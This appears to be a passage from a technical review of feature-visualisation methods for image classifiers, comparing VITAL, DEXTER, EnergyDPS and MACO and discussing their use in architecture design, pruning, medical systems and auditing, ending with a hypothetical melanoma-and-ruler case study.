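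A VITAL image in effect summarises its reference photographs, so it can contain anything they have in common, including features that matter little to the unit being visualised. The method can reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. With these weights, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed the cap and its spore colour. Without them, it included the stem, which people use to recognise a mushroom but which apparently mattered less to the network. The researchers call this a "trade-off between enhancing human interpretability and maintaining faithfulness". For categories, their standard version leaves the weights out, so by their account its images are easier to recognise but less faithful.

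VITAL's visualisations also change with the reference images. The researchers added 20 photographs from other categories to the reference set. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, then recognised the intended category in 47% of the visualisations, down from 67%. ResNet50, the network under study, still assigned 99.9% of them to the right category. The units themselves had not changed, so VITAL depends on the image collection used, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for dataset examples.

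Using references helps when a unit responds to several things. Görgün and colleagues can sort the patches that activate a unit into groups and make a separate image for each group. For one ResNet50 channel, this produced images of a burrito and a dog's body, while MACO made a single picture. But the separation comes from the patches, so anyone who looked at the groups of patches would have learned the same thing.

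### Searching through prompts

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion can make visualisations much more realistic than either of these constraints can. Many diffusion models take a text prompt, and researchers can optimise the prompt instead of the pixels. DiffExplainer, an early system of this kind, optimises a list of numbers that replaces words in the prompt. The images are realistic, but people can't read the optimised prompt.

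*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) replaces these numbers with real words. BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws an image from it, and the classifier processes the image. The system then sends a signal back from the classifier's output to adjust a set of numbers that influence which words BERT chooses. This signal is weak when it reaches them, so the system also records which words have worked best on average and adjusts the same numbers to make BERT more likely to choose those words. BERT itself doesn't change. The search takes about ten minutes per category.

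One advantage of words is that researchers can test them on photographs. Carnemolla and colleagues did this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. A classifier trained in the ordinary way correctly classified only 47.7% of its worst group. The researchers found words that activate the classifier, used CLIP to select photographs that match them, and retrained the classifier to do well on the resulting groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same kind of retraining with groups labelled by people. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads the classifier, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 90.5%. The words could therefore be used to find groups of real photographs that were relevant to the classifier's behaviour. However, these results don't show that the synthetic images are useful, because nobody had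 to learn anything from them.

Another of their experiments shows how much of a picture can come from the generator. They chose 30 ImageNet categories, 15 in which the features under study belonged to the object itself and 15 in which they belonged to something that accompanies it. For each category, they made 100 images from DEXTER's prompts and another 100 from the category's name alone.

| Features under study | Successful images, name only | Successful images, DEXTER's prompts |
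|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 86 in 100 | 88 in 100 |
| Accompany the object | 43 in 100 | 63 in 100 |

For the first group, the optimised prompt did little better than the name alone. Stable Diffusion can draw the object accurately, and the classifier labels the drawings correctly, so a reader would learn little about this particular classifier from a realistic picture of the object. The 20-point gain in the second group is more informative, although the results varied widely between categories.

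Zhou and colleagues object that prompts can't express everything a hidden unit may respond to, such as a texture with no name. They tried DEXTER on a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to detect wing-like patterns. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while images from other methods reached about 15. The result covers only one feature, but it fits their argument that a search limited to real words can miss what a feature responds to.

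DiffExplainer doesn't fail in this way. Over 100 features, its images reached an average activation of 15.3, close to the averages for MACO and for Zhou and colleagues' own method. Zhou and colleagues still criticise it because its images often show something different from the dataset examples, but that may be an advantage. If an image of a different subject activates the feature just as strongly, the feature may respond to both subjects, and the top photographs may show only one of them. Testing the feature on photographs of the second subject would show whether it responds to both.

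### EnergyDPS samples images instead of finding a peak

Zhou and colleagues start from a different question. Instead of asking which image activates a feature most, they ask what natural images look like when the feature is active. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $q(x)$ the distribution they want. They require the average activation under $q$ to reach a chosen level $m$, and among all the distributions that meet this requirement they choose the one closest to $p$. The answer is

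$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ is large enough to give an average activation of $m$. To see why, take any other distribution $q$ with the same average. Its KL divergence from $p$ works out as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta m - \log Z.$$

The last two terms are the same for every such $q$, and the first is never negative. It is zero only when $q$ equals $q_\beta$, so no other choice is closer to natural images.

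Changing $\beta$ in the formula also lets a researcher look at different levels of activation. Suppose that 90% of photographs don't activate a feature, 9% show a tennis court and give an activation of 2, and 1% show a tennis ball and give 4. With $\beta = 1$, about 31% of the samples show a court and 26% a ball. With $\beta = 2$, the shares are 14% and 84%. Zhou and colleagues found a real feature that behaved much like this. Its samples showed a tennis ball at high activations and green surfaces and line markings at low ones, which someone who saw only the strongest responses would have missed.

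Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as a stand-in for $p$. At each denoising step, the model predicts the finished image. The method then calculates how to change the current noisy image to raise the feature's activation in that prediction, and shifts the image slightly in that direction. This only approximates the formula, because exact sampling would require knowing the form of $q_\beta$ at every noise level, which the researchers acknowledge is generally infeasible.

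Even an exact sampler would not separate causes from their companions. If two images have the same activation, the formula gives

$$\frac{q_\beta(x_1)}{q_\beta(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)},$$

so the feature has no influence on which of them appears more often. If a unit responds to grass and most grassy photographs in $p$ contain cows, most of the samples will contain cows too. The sampler is working correctly, because it is meant to show typical images that activate the unit.

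Zhou and colleagues guided the sampler with both a feature and a text prompt about a great white shark. The match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41 on their scale and the content of the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They conclude that researchers shouldn't add prompts when studying a feature. But even without a prompt, a diffusion model is biased towards some kinds of content, and it can add content that hardly affects the activation. Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

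### Whether clearer pictures are more accurate

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a large vision model, all of which could reach high activations. They tuned each method to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. Raters then saw four images at a time without knowing which method had produced them, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear this was from 1 to 4.

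The human raters gave EnergyDPS an average score of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The paper says there were four human raters, but these averages match the scores of only the first three. With all four, the averages are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. EnergyDPS still has the highest average, and every human rater preferred it, as did the two AI models that took part. But most of its lead over MACO comes from one person, who gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The other three gave them 2.65 and 2.35 on average.

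The raters didn't have to predict anything about the features, so a set of images with a clear but wrong theme would also have scored well. The study also left out dataset examples, the obvious alternative. Zhou and colleagues present the time needed to search a dataset as a disadvantage, at 4,252 seconds per sample compared with 96 for EnergyDPS. However, one pass through the photographs could record the activations of all 100 features in little more than an hour. Making four EnergyDPS images for each feature would take more than ten hours.

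Automatic measures of image quality have the same limitation. When the researchers replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, one quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, and another hardly changed (6.74 against 6.78). A faces-only model is a poor source of pictures for most features, yet its images scored higher than MACO's on both measures. These measures apparently reflect how good a picture looks far more than whether it suits the feature.

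Running the images through a network tests more directly how it processes them. Görgün and colleagues fed category images back to the networks used to generate them. They tested the Fourier method and several others, including DeepInversion, which raises the category's score while matching general statistics of the network's activations. The last column below gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the average and spread of their activations in a late layer. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to photographs.

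| Images for ResNet50 | ResNet50 chooses the intended category | CLIP chooses the intended category | Distance from photographs (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21% | 7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 59 |
| Photographs | – | 69% | – |

DeepInversion's images were the closest to photographs in ResNet50's late activations, but CLIP usually failed to recognise them, and Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in its images of dogs. So an image can produce activations like a photograph's, at least in this layer, and still be hard for people or other models to recognise. VITAL did well on both measures, but it optimises images to match the activations of photographs in this same network, so its low distance mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, and its CLIP result is a more independent test.

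The evidence on MACO conflicts. Fel and colleagues found that its images were 19–40% closer than Fourier images to photographs of their category in the intermediate layers of three networks. Of the tests of MACO, this is the most similar to the path comparison of Geirhos and colleagues, but the paper doesn't report the distances they used as reference points, which are those between photographs of the same category and between photographs of different ones. Görgün and colleagues measured distances in a late layer of five networks and found that MACO was closer than the Fourier method in two and further away in three.

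The two groups also disagree about whether classifiers recognise MACO's images. Fel and colleagues made images for one version of ResNet, and six other classifiers recognised 82–97% of them. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 recognised 29% of the MACO images made for it. The groups used different image sizes and different trained networks, so both results may be accurate, but MACO's quality evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

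The settings Görgün and colleagues used may also not have suited the older methods. For 90 hidden units, their MACO and Fourier images usually activated the unit less than its 50 best photographs did. Both methods are meant to raise the activation, and in other studies optimised images have activated units far more than photographs have. Poor tuning of the older methods may therefore explain part of VITAL's lead.

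Fel and colleagues tested whether two of the methods help people make predictions. In a version of the occlusion task, 174 participants saw MACO images, Fourier images or no images. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no images. The better version of MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, which would raise someone's accuracy from 70% to 85%, and the benefit extended to deeper networks. This is the best evidence that a more natural-looking visualisation can improve people's predictions.

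The test included only output units, such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot". One of the two squares hid whatever most affected the unit, and the other hid a different object or another part of the same one. A participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation can choose the version where the broccoli is still visible. The word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. A group that saw only the category's name would have shown whether the pictures add anything. Hidden units have no such name, so the result may not apply to them.

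Fel and colleagues also excluded 17 of the 191 people they recruited because they scored significantly below chance. Some may have misunderstood the question, but misleading visualisations would also push people below chance, so the exclusion may have removed the best evidence of whether that happened. It would help to know how many of the 17 saw each kind of image.

Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test of VITAL with 42 people and did include hidden units. For nine hidden units of ResNet50, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. For four category units, the figures were 100%, 93% and 90%. These gaps are small. The category percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO three answers.

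The VITAL paper reports no results for people who saw no visualisations, and such people can do very well. In a pilot study for the MACO paper, participants who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues changed the task for this reason. Without a similar control, we can't tell how much of VITAL's 95% came from the visualisations and how much from looking at the photographs.

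Görgün and colleagues' larger study, with 58 people, instead asked participants to rate how well images matched a category's name or a unit's reference photographs, and to describe other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. For hidden units, though, it builds its images from patches that strongly activate the unit, and participants compared them with photographs that were also chosen for strongly activating it. A good match therefore shows that VITAL summarises such photographs well, but not that its images help people predict more than the photographs themselves would.

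None of these papers compares its method with dataset examples in a prediction test. The hardest version of the two-photograph test, which uses photographs from the 99th percentile instead of the extremes, would be especially useful for evaluating EnergyDPS. EnergyDPS is the only one of these methods designed to show a feature at a chosen level of activation, and both the Fourier images and natural references did badly on this version of the test.

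## What follows for architecture design and safety-critical use

A designer might change a layer because its feature visualisations look bad, but will usually learn quickly whether the change was a mistake, because designers test new networks on photographs. People who check a medical or driving system might approve it because its visualisations look sensible. If the system is faulty, they may not find out until it is in use.

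### From a misread picture to a decision

If every image optimised for a network's second layer contains a fine grid, the grid may come from the gradient of a strided layer. It would then appear even with random weights, so it would not show that the layer had learned something useless. Reducing the stride from two pixels to one would remove the grid, but the layer would have four times as many positions to compute. If accuracy stayed the same, the only benefit of the extra computation would be cleaner pictures.

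The stride may be a real fault in the architecture. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* points out that uneven gradients make a network respond much more to some pixels than to their neighbours, "for no good reason". The article asks whether better architectures could remove the need to clean up visualisations, but leaves the wider implications open. A grid pattern in a visualisation is a reason to try a different stride and measure the result.

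Feature visualisations pose a different danger when someone uses them to check a finished system. An engineer might visualise the "pedestrian" unit of a driving system and see upright figures with legs. This is some evidence that upright figures activate the unit, but hardly any evidence about how it responds to a person in a wheelchair or a child half hidden by a parked car. An engineer who approves the system because of the picture is treating the unit's strongest response as a guide to its weaker ones. If the picture had shown a mess of coloured stripes, the same engineer might have rejected a reliable detector and kept an older one that misses more pedestrians.

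### Zeiler and Fergus's changes to AlexNet

The best-known design change prompted by visualisations comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by Zeiler and Fergus (2013). They started from AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" made its images from photographs. The researchers ran a photograph through the network, picked one activation, set the others in its layer to zero and worked back to the pixels, applying each layer's filters in reverse and setting negative values to zero. Max pooling can't be undone exactly, so they recorded where the largest number in each window had been and put the values back in the same places. Because those positions come from one photograph, the result looks like a piece of that photograph in which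 the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out. The method doesn't use an optimiser to seek a stronger response, so nothing moves the result away from natural images.

Zeiler and Fergus saw two problems in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, and its second-layer visualisations contained aliasing artefacts, which they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4 pixels. Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to follow a pattern. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the filter moves 4 pixels at a time, each step lands one fifth of a cycle earlier than the last, and the output looks like stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. A filter that moves 2 pixels at a time samples each cycle two and a half times, which is enough to distinguish the 5-pixel stripes from 20-pixel ones.

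Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the stride from four to two. The table gives the errors they measured on ImageNet's validation photographs. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the five the network rates most probable.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
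| Their changed network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The changed network with more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Some of the improvement may have come from something other than what Zeiler and Fergus saw in the visualisations. They also restored some connections in layers 3 to 5 that were missing because AlexNet's designers had split it between two graphics processors. The last row of the table shows that simply adding channels reduced the error further.

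Some of the artefacts may have come from the visualisation method. Working back through a strided layer can leave a checkerboard pattern, as can computing a gradient. With filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of four, some pixels fall under nine filter positions and others under four, a ratio of 2.25. With the new settings, the counts are sixteen and nine, a ratio of 1.78. So the new network's pictures might have looked somewhat cleaner even if its filters were no better. Zeiler and Fergus didn't have to settle this, because they trained the new network and measured its error.

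The case is good evidence that pictures can suggest useful changes, but it doesn't support the use of off-distribution images, because every second-layer picture was produced from a photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) shows how much the method depends on photographs. It describes a network without max pooling, so there are no positions of maxima to record and one can project an activation back without a photograph. For the higher layers, this failed to produce sharp, recognisable images. The network's first layer also lacked the usual Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular orientations, but they appeared in the third layer. A designer who expects edge detectors at the start of every network might mistake their later appearance for a fault and try to fix it.

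Zeiler and Fergus also found that an accurate visualisation of the channel that responds most strongly to an image can still mislead someone about what the network's decision depends on. They covered different regions of a photograph of a car and recorded what changed. The strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct label fell most when they covered the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the label depended on a dog.

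### Design changes based on synthetic images

Some researchers have used purely synthetic images to prune networks, which means removing filters to save computation. In *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning*, Qin, Yu and Liu (2018) used activation maximisation to make an image for every filter, then grouped the filters in each layer by how similar their images were. They took similar images as a sign that the filters were redundant. Within each group, they removed the filters that mattered least according to gradients measured on training images, then briefly retrained the network.

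Removing filters this way cut the computation of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, by 44% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy was 91.1% before retraining and 93.3% after, about the same as the original network's. Removing the same number of filters using a standard gradient-based ranking without groups gave 73.2% before retraining and 92.3% after.

When Qin and colleagues removed 40% of VGG-16's filters, accuracy on ten ImageNet categories fell from 93.8% to 25.1%, barely better than the 24.4% from the gradient ranking. Retraining then raised it to 94.3%, so the good final accuracy depended heavily on retraining. The initial drop doesn't fit well with their reasoning that filters with the same function can ideally replace one another, but it doesn't prove that the picture-based groups contained the wrong filters. If two identical filters each contribute 5 to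 a unit in the next layer, removing one reduces the total from 10 to 5, and the unit may stop working until retraining doubles the remaining weight.

They also compared images crudely, pixel by pixel, so two images of the same black and white stripes, one shifted by the width of a stripe, would count as completely different. Hubens, Mancas and colleagues (2022), in *Improve Convolutional Neural Network Pruning by Maximizing Filter Variety*, avoided some of this problem by running the synthetic images through AlexNet and comparing its activations. They kept one filter from each group. Across two architectures and three datasets, grouping improved accuracy in almost every test, by up to about 5 percentage points for the same amount of pruning. In one of the exceptions, a heavily pruned VGG-16, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 79.0%.

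Hubens and colleagues describe a filter's synthetic image as the feature it is "the most sensitive to when processing a natural image". Pruning filters grouped by these images can work even if that claim is false, because two filters with nearly the same weights will produce nearly the same synthetic image, whether or not it resembles anything they respond to in photographs. It's also unclear how much the images contribute, since grouping itself spreads the pruning across different kinds of filter. Comparing this method with grouping filters by their activations on photographs, or at random, would show whether the synthetic images work better.

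*CNNPruner* (2020), a tool that helps people choose which filters to prune, highlights what each filter picks out of a real image instead of generating a synthetic one. In its example, two filters pick out the silhouette of a mountain and two others its texture. Users therefore needn't assume that a synthetic image predicts how a filter responds to photographs, but a single example doesn't show how the filter responds to other subjects, such as faces.

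Researchers also use synthetic images to compare finished designs. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) compares visualisations from ResNet18 and PFNet18, which uses filters fixed in advance, and says PFNet18's "look more convincing" on two datasets. The paper studies the choice of filters in a separate quantitative experiment, so the design doesn't depend on this impression.

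Judging architectures by their feature visualisations would be risky. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an image prior may favour one network over another, and that networks of different depths often need different optimisation settings. One network's pictures may therefore look better because the method suits it. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, also describes interpretation as subjective and usually based on visual inspection by the people who developed the method.

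Geirhos and colleagues suggest that designers build networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable, for example by making the networks more linear. This suggestion follows from their theorems, but nobody has yet shown how much accuracy such a network would lose. Its visualisations would also be trustworthy only to the extent that the structure holds for the inputs the network receives.

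### Medicine and other high-stakes uses

In medicine, a wrong explanation of a network's decision could hurt someone. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. An explanation attributes its decision to a neuron for lung opacity, but the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its X-rays. A doctor who believes the explanation might trust the diagnosis and choose the wrong treatment. The danger is the same whether the neuron's label came from a synthetic image or from a set of X-rays, since every X-ray in the set that shows an opaque lung might also carry the marking.

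A feature visualisation might expose this mistake by showing only the marking. It might also hide the mistake if a generator added a realistic diseased lung, just as it might add a cow to a picture of grass.

*Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a study of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease, presents activation maximisation as a way to find out what features a network has learned. Its example pictures come from VGG16, a general image classifier. Readers know what fur looks like and can judge a picture of it, but few people know what the relevant patterns in a three-dimensional brain scan should look like, so a plausible picture would be harder to challenge.

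Görgün and colleagues justified VITAL by arguing that people need to understand how networks reach high-stakes decisions. However, they tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, where mistakes such as confusing two breeds of dog have low stakes. Borowski and colleagues cite studies in medicine and meteorology as real-world tests of explanation methods, but these methods include much more than feature visualisation. For example, some map the important pixels in a given image.

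None of these works documents a case in which a synthetic visualisation led to a wrong design or a harmful deployment, so the risk remains an inference. The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because none of the researchers set out to find them, and a company that had approved a faulty system would have little reason to publish how it happened. For a misread picture to injure a patient, someone has to believe the misreading, let it influence a decision, and skip or overlook any other test that would reveal the mistake. The experiments with participants address the first step. How often hospitals or carmakers take the other two depends on their procedures, which experiments on GoogLeNet don't measure.

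### Auditing a model that someone else built

Some researchers want auditors to use feature visualisations too. Nguyen and colleagues proposed including them in the testbeds for AI applications, and Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal to use them for auditing. The method could appeal to outside auditors because they can optimise an image if they have the network, even if they can't get the training photographs. *DORA* (2022), a paper on finding unusual units in networks, calls the method "data-agnostic".

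A model's developer can alter its feature visualisations while leaving its behaviour on natural inputs almost unchanged, so the visualisations are weak evidence in a third-party audit. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator, for example, can't rely on them. The researchers don't know whether a company would ever try this.

Adding dataset examples doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, other researchers have shown that people can manipulate these too. An auditor can rely more on the model's answers to photographs that the developer has never seen, although this tests only the kinds of photograph the auditor thought to collect. A visualisation may suggest another kind to include, even if the auditor doesn't trust it.

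### Using visualisations to form hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring but not for confirming, and advise researchers always to combine it with other methods, including dataset examples. They also ask anyone who proposes a new kind of visualisation to test it using the team's comparison with photographs.

The difference between exploring and confirming affects how much evidence a test provides. Yan and colleagues treat the search for a neuron's label as a kind of learning, in which the researcher picks the concept that best matches the neuron's activations on a set of images. They prove a limit on how far a measured match can be from the true one. When the measure is accuracy, so that the neuron and the concept must both be present or both absent, the error is at most

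$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of images and $K$ the number of concepts considered. With 200 images, 95% confidence and a single concept chosen beforehand, the limit is about 10 percentage points. If the researcher tries 1,000 concepts on the same images and keeps the best, it is about 16 points, and getting back to 10 would take about 575 images. A visualisation can help here by suggesting one concept before the researcher looks at the test images. The guarantee assumes that the images are independent draws from the population of interest, so it wouldn't cover a hospital with different cameras.

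In a hypothetical example, a classifier estimates the probability that a skin lesion is melanoma, and one channel's visualisation shows rows of short, dark, evenly spaced lines, like the edge of a ruler. If doctors tend to put a ruler beside lesions that worry them, rulers predict melanoma in the training photographs and the classifier may have learned to use them. The visualisation has already been useful, because without it people might not have thought of rulers.

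The researcher writes down the prediction that photographs with a ruler will raise the channel's activation above a certain threshold and photographs without one won't. They set the threshold using other photographs, then collect 100 pairs. Each pair has one photograph with a ruler and one without, matched for diagnosis, lesion size, skin tone, camera and clinic. Without matching, a channel that responds to large lesions could be mistaken for a ruler detector.

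| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 84 | 16 |
| No ruler | 22 | 78 |

The prediction was right for 162 of 200 photographs (81%). Counting false positives and false negatives separately is useful because a label can be useless even when its accuracy is high. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept appears in one image in 1,000. The neuron's activation matches the concept's presence or absence in 95% of images, yet fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept.

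The researcher looks at the 22 photographs that activated the channel but contain no ruler, and finds that 17 show dark hairs lying side by side. The channel seems to respond to rows of thin dark lines, including the markings on a ruler. The researcher formed this new hypothesis after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new photographs.

None of this shows that rulers affect the diagnosis. To test whether they do, the researcher edits the ruler out of each of the 100 photographs that have one and fills the gap with skin. Editing can leave smudges that affect the classifier, so the researcher also makes a second set of edits, replacing a patch of plain skin of the same size and leaving the ruler in place. In a third test, the researcher leaves the photograph unedited and fixes the channel at the activation it has when the ruler is gone. The classifier diagnoses melanoma when the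 probability is above 0.5.

| Test | Average probability of melanoma | Diagnoses that change |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.62 | – |
| Ruler edited out | 0.47 | 19 in 100 |
| Plain skin replaced | 0.60 | 3 in 100 |
| Ruler left in, channel fixed | 0.58 | 5 in 100 |

Removing the ruler lowers the probability by 0.15, and the editing itself seems to account for about 0.02 of this. The classifier therefore uses rulers, but fixing the channel lowers the probability by only 0.04, so most of the ruler's influence must reach the diagnosis through other units. Switching off this channel would leave most of the fault in place. It would be better to retrain the classifier on photographs in which rulers are equally common beside harmless and dangerous lesions, and then repeat the edits on photographs from another hospital.

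The researcher should also check which diagnoses changed. If 12 of the 19 lesions were melanomas, the classifier had been right about them partly because a doctor was worried enough to measure them. It might miss similar melanomas in photographs that patients take at home.

If removing the ruler had silenced the channel but left the probability at 0.62, the edits would have shown that the channel detects rulers but that the diagnoses of these lesions don't depend on them. Someone who rejected the classifier because of the visualisation would then have wrongly assumed that the ruler affected the diagnosis.
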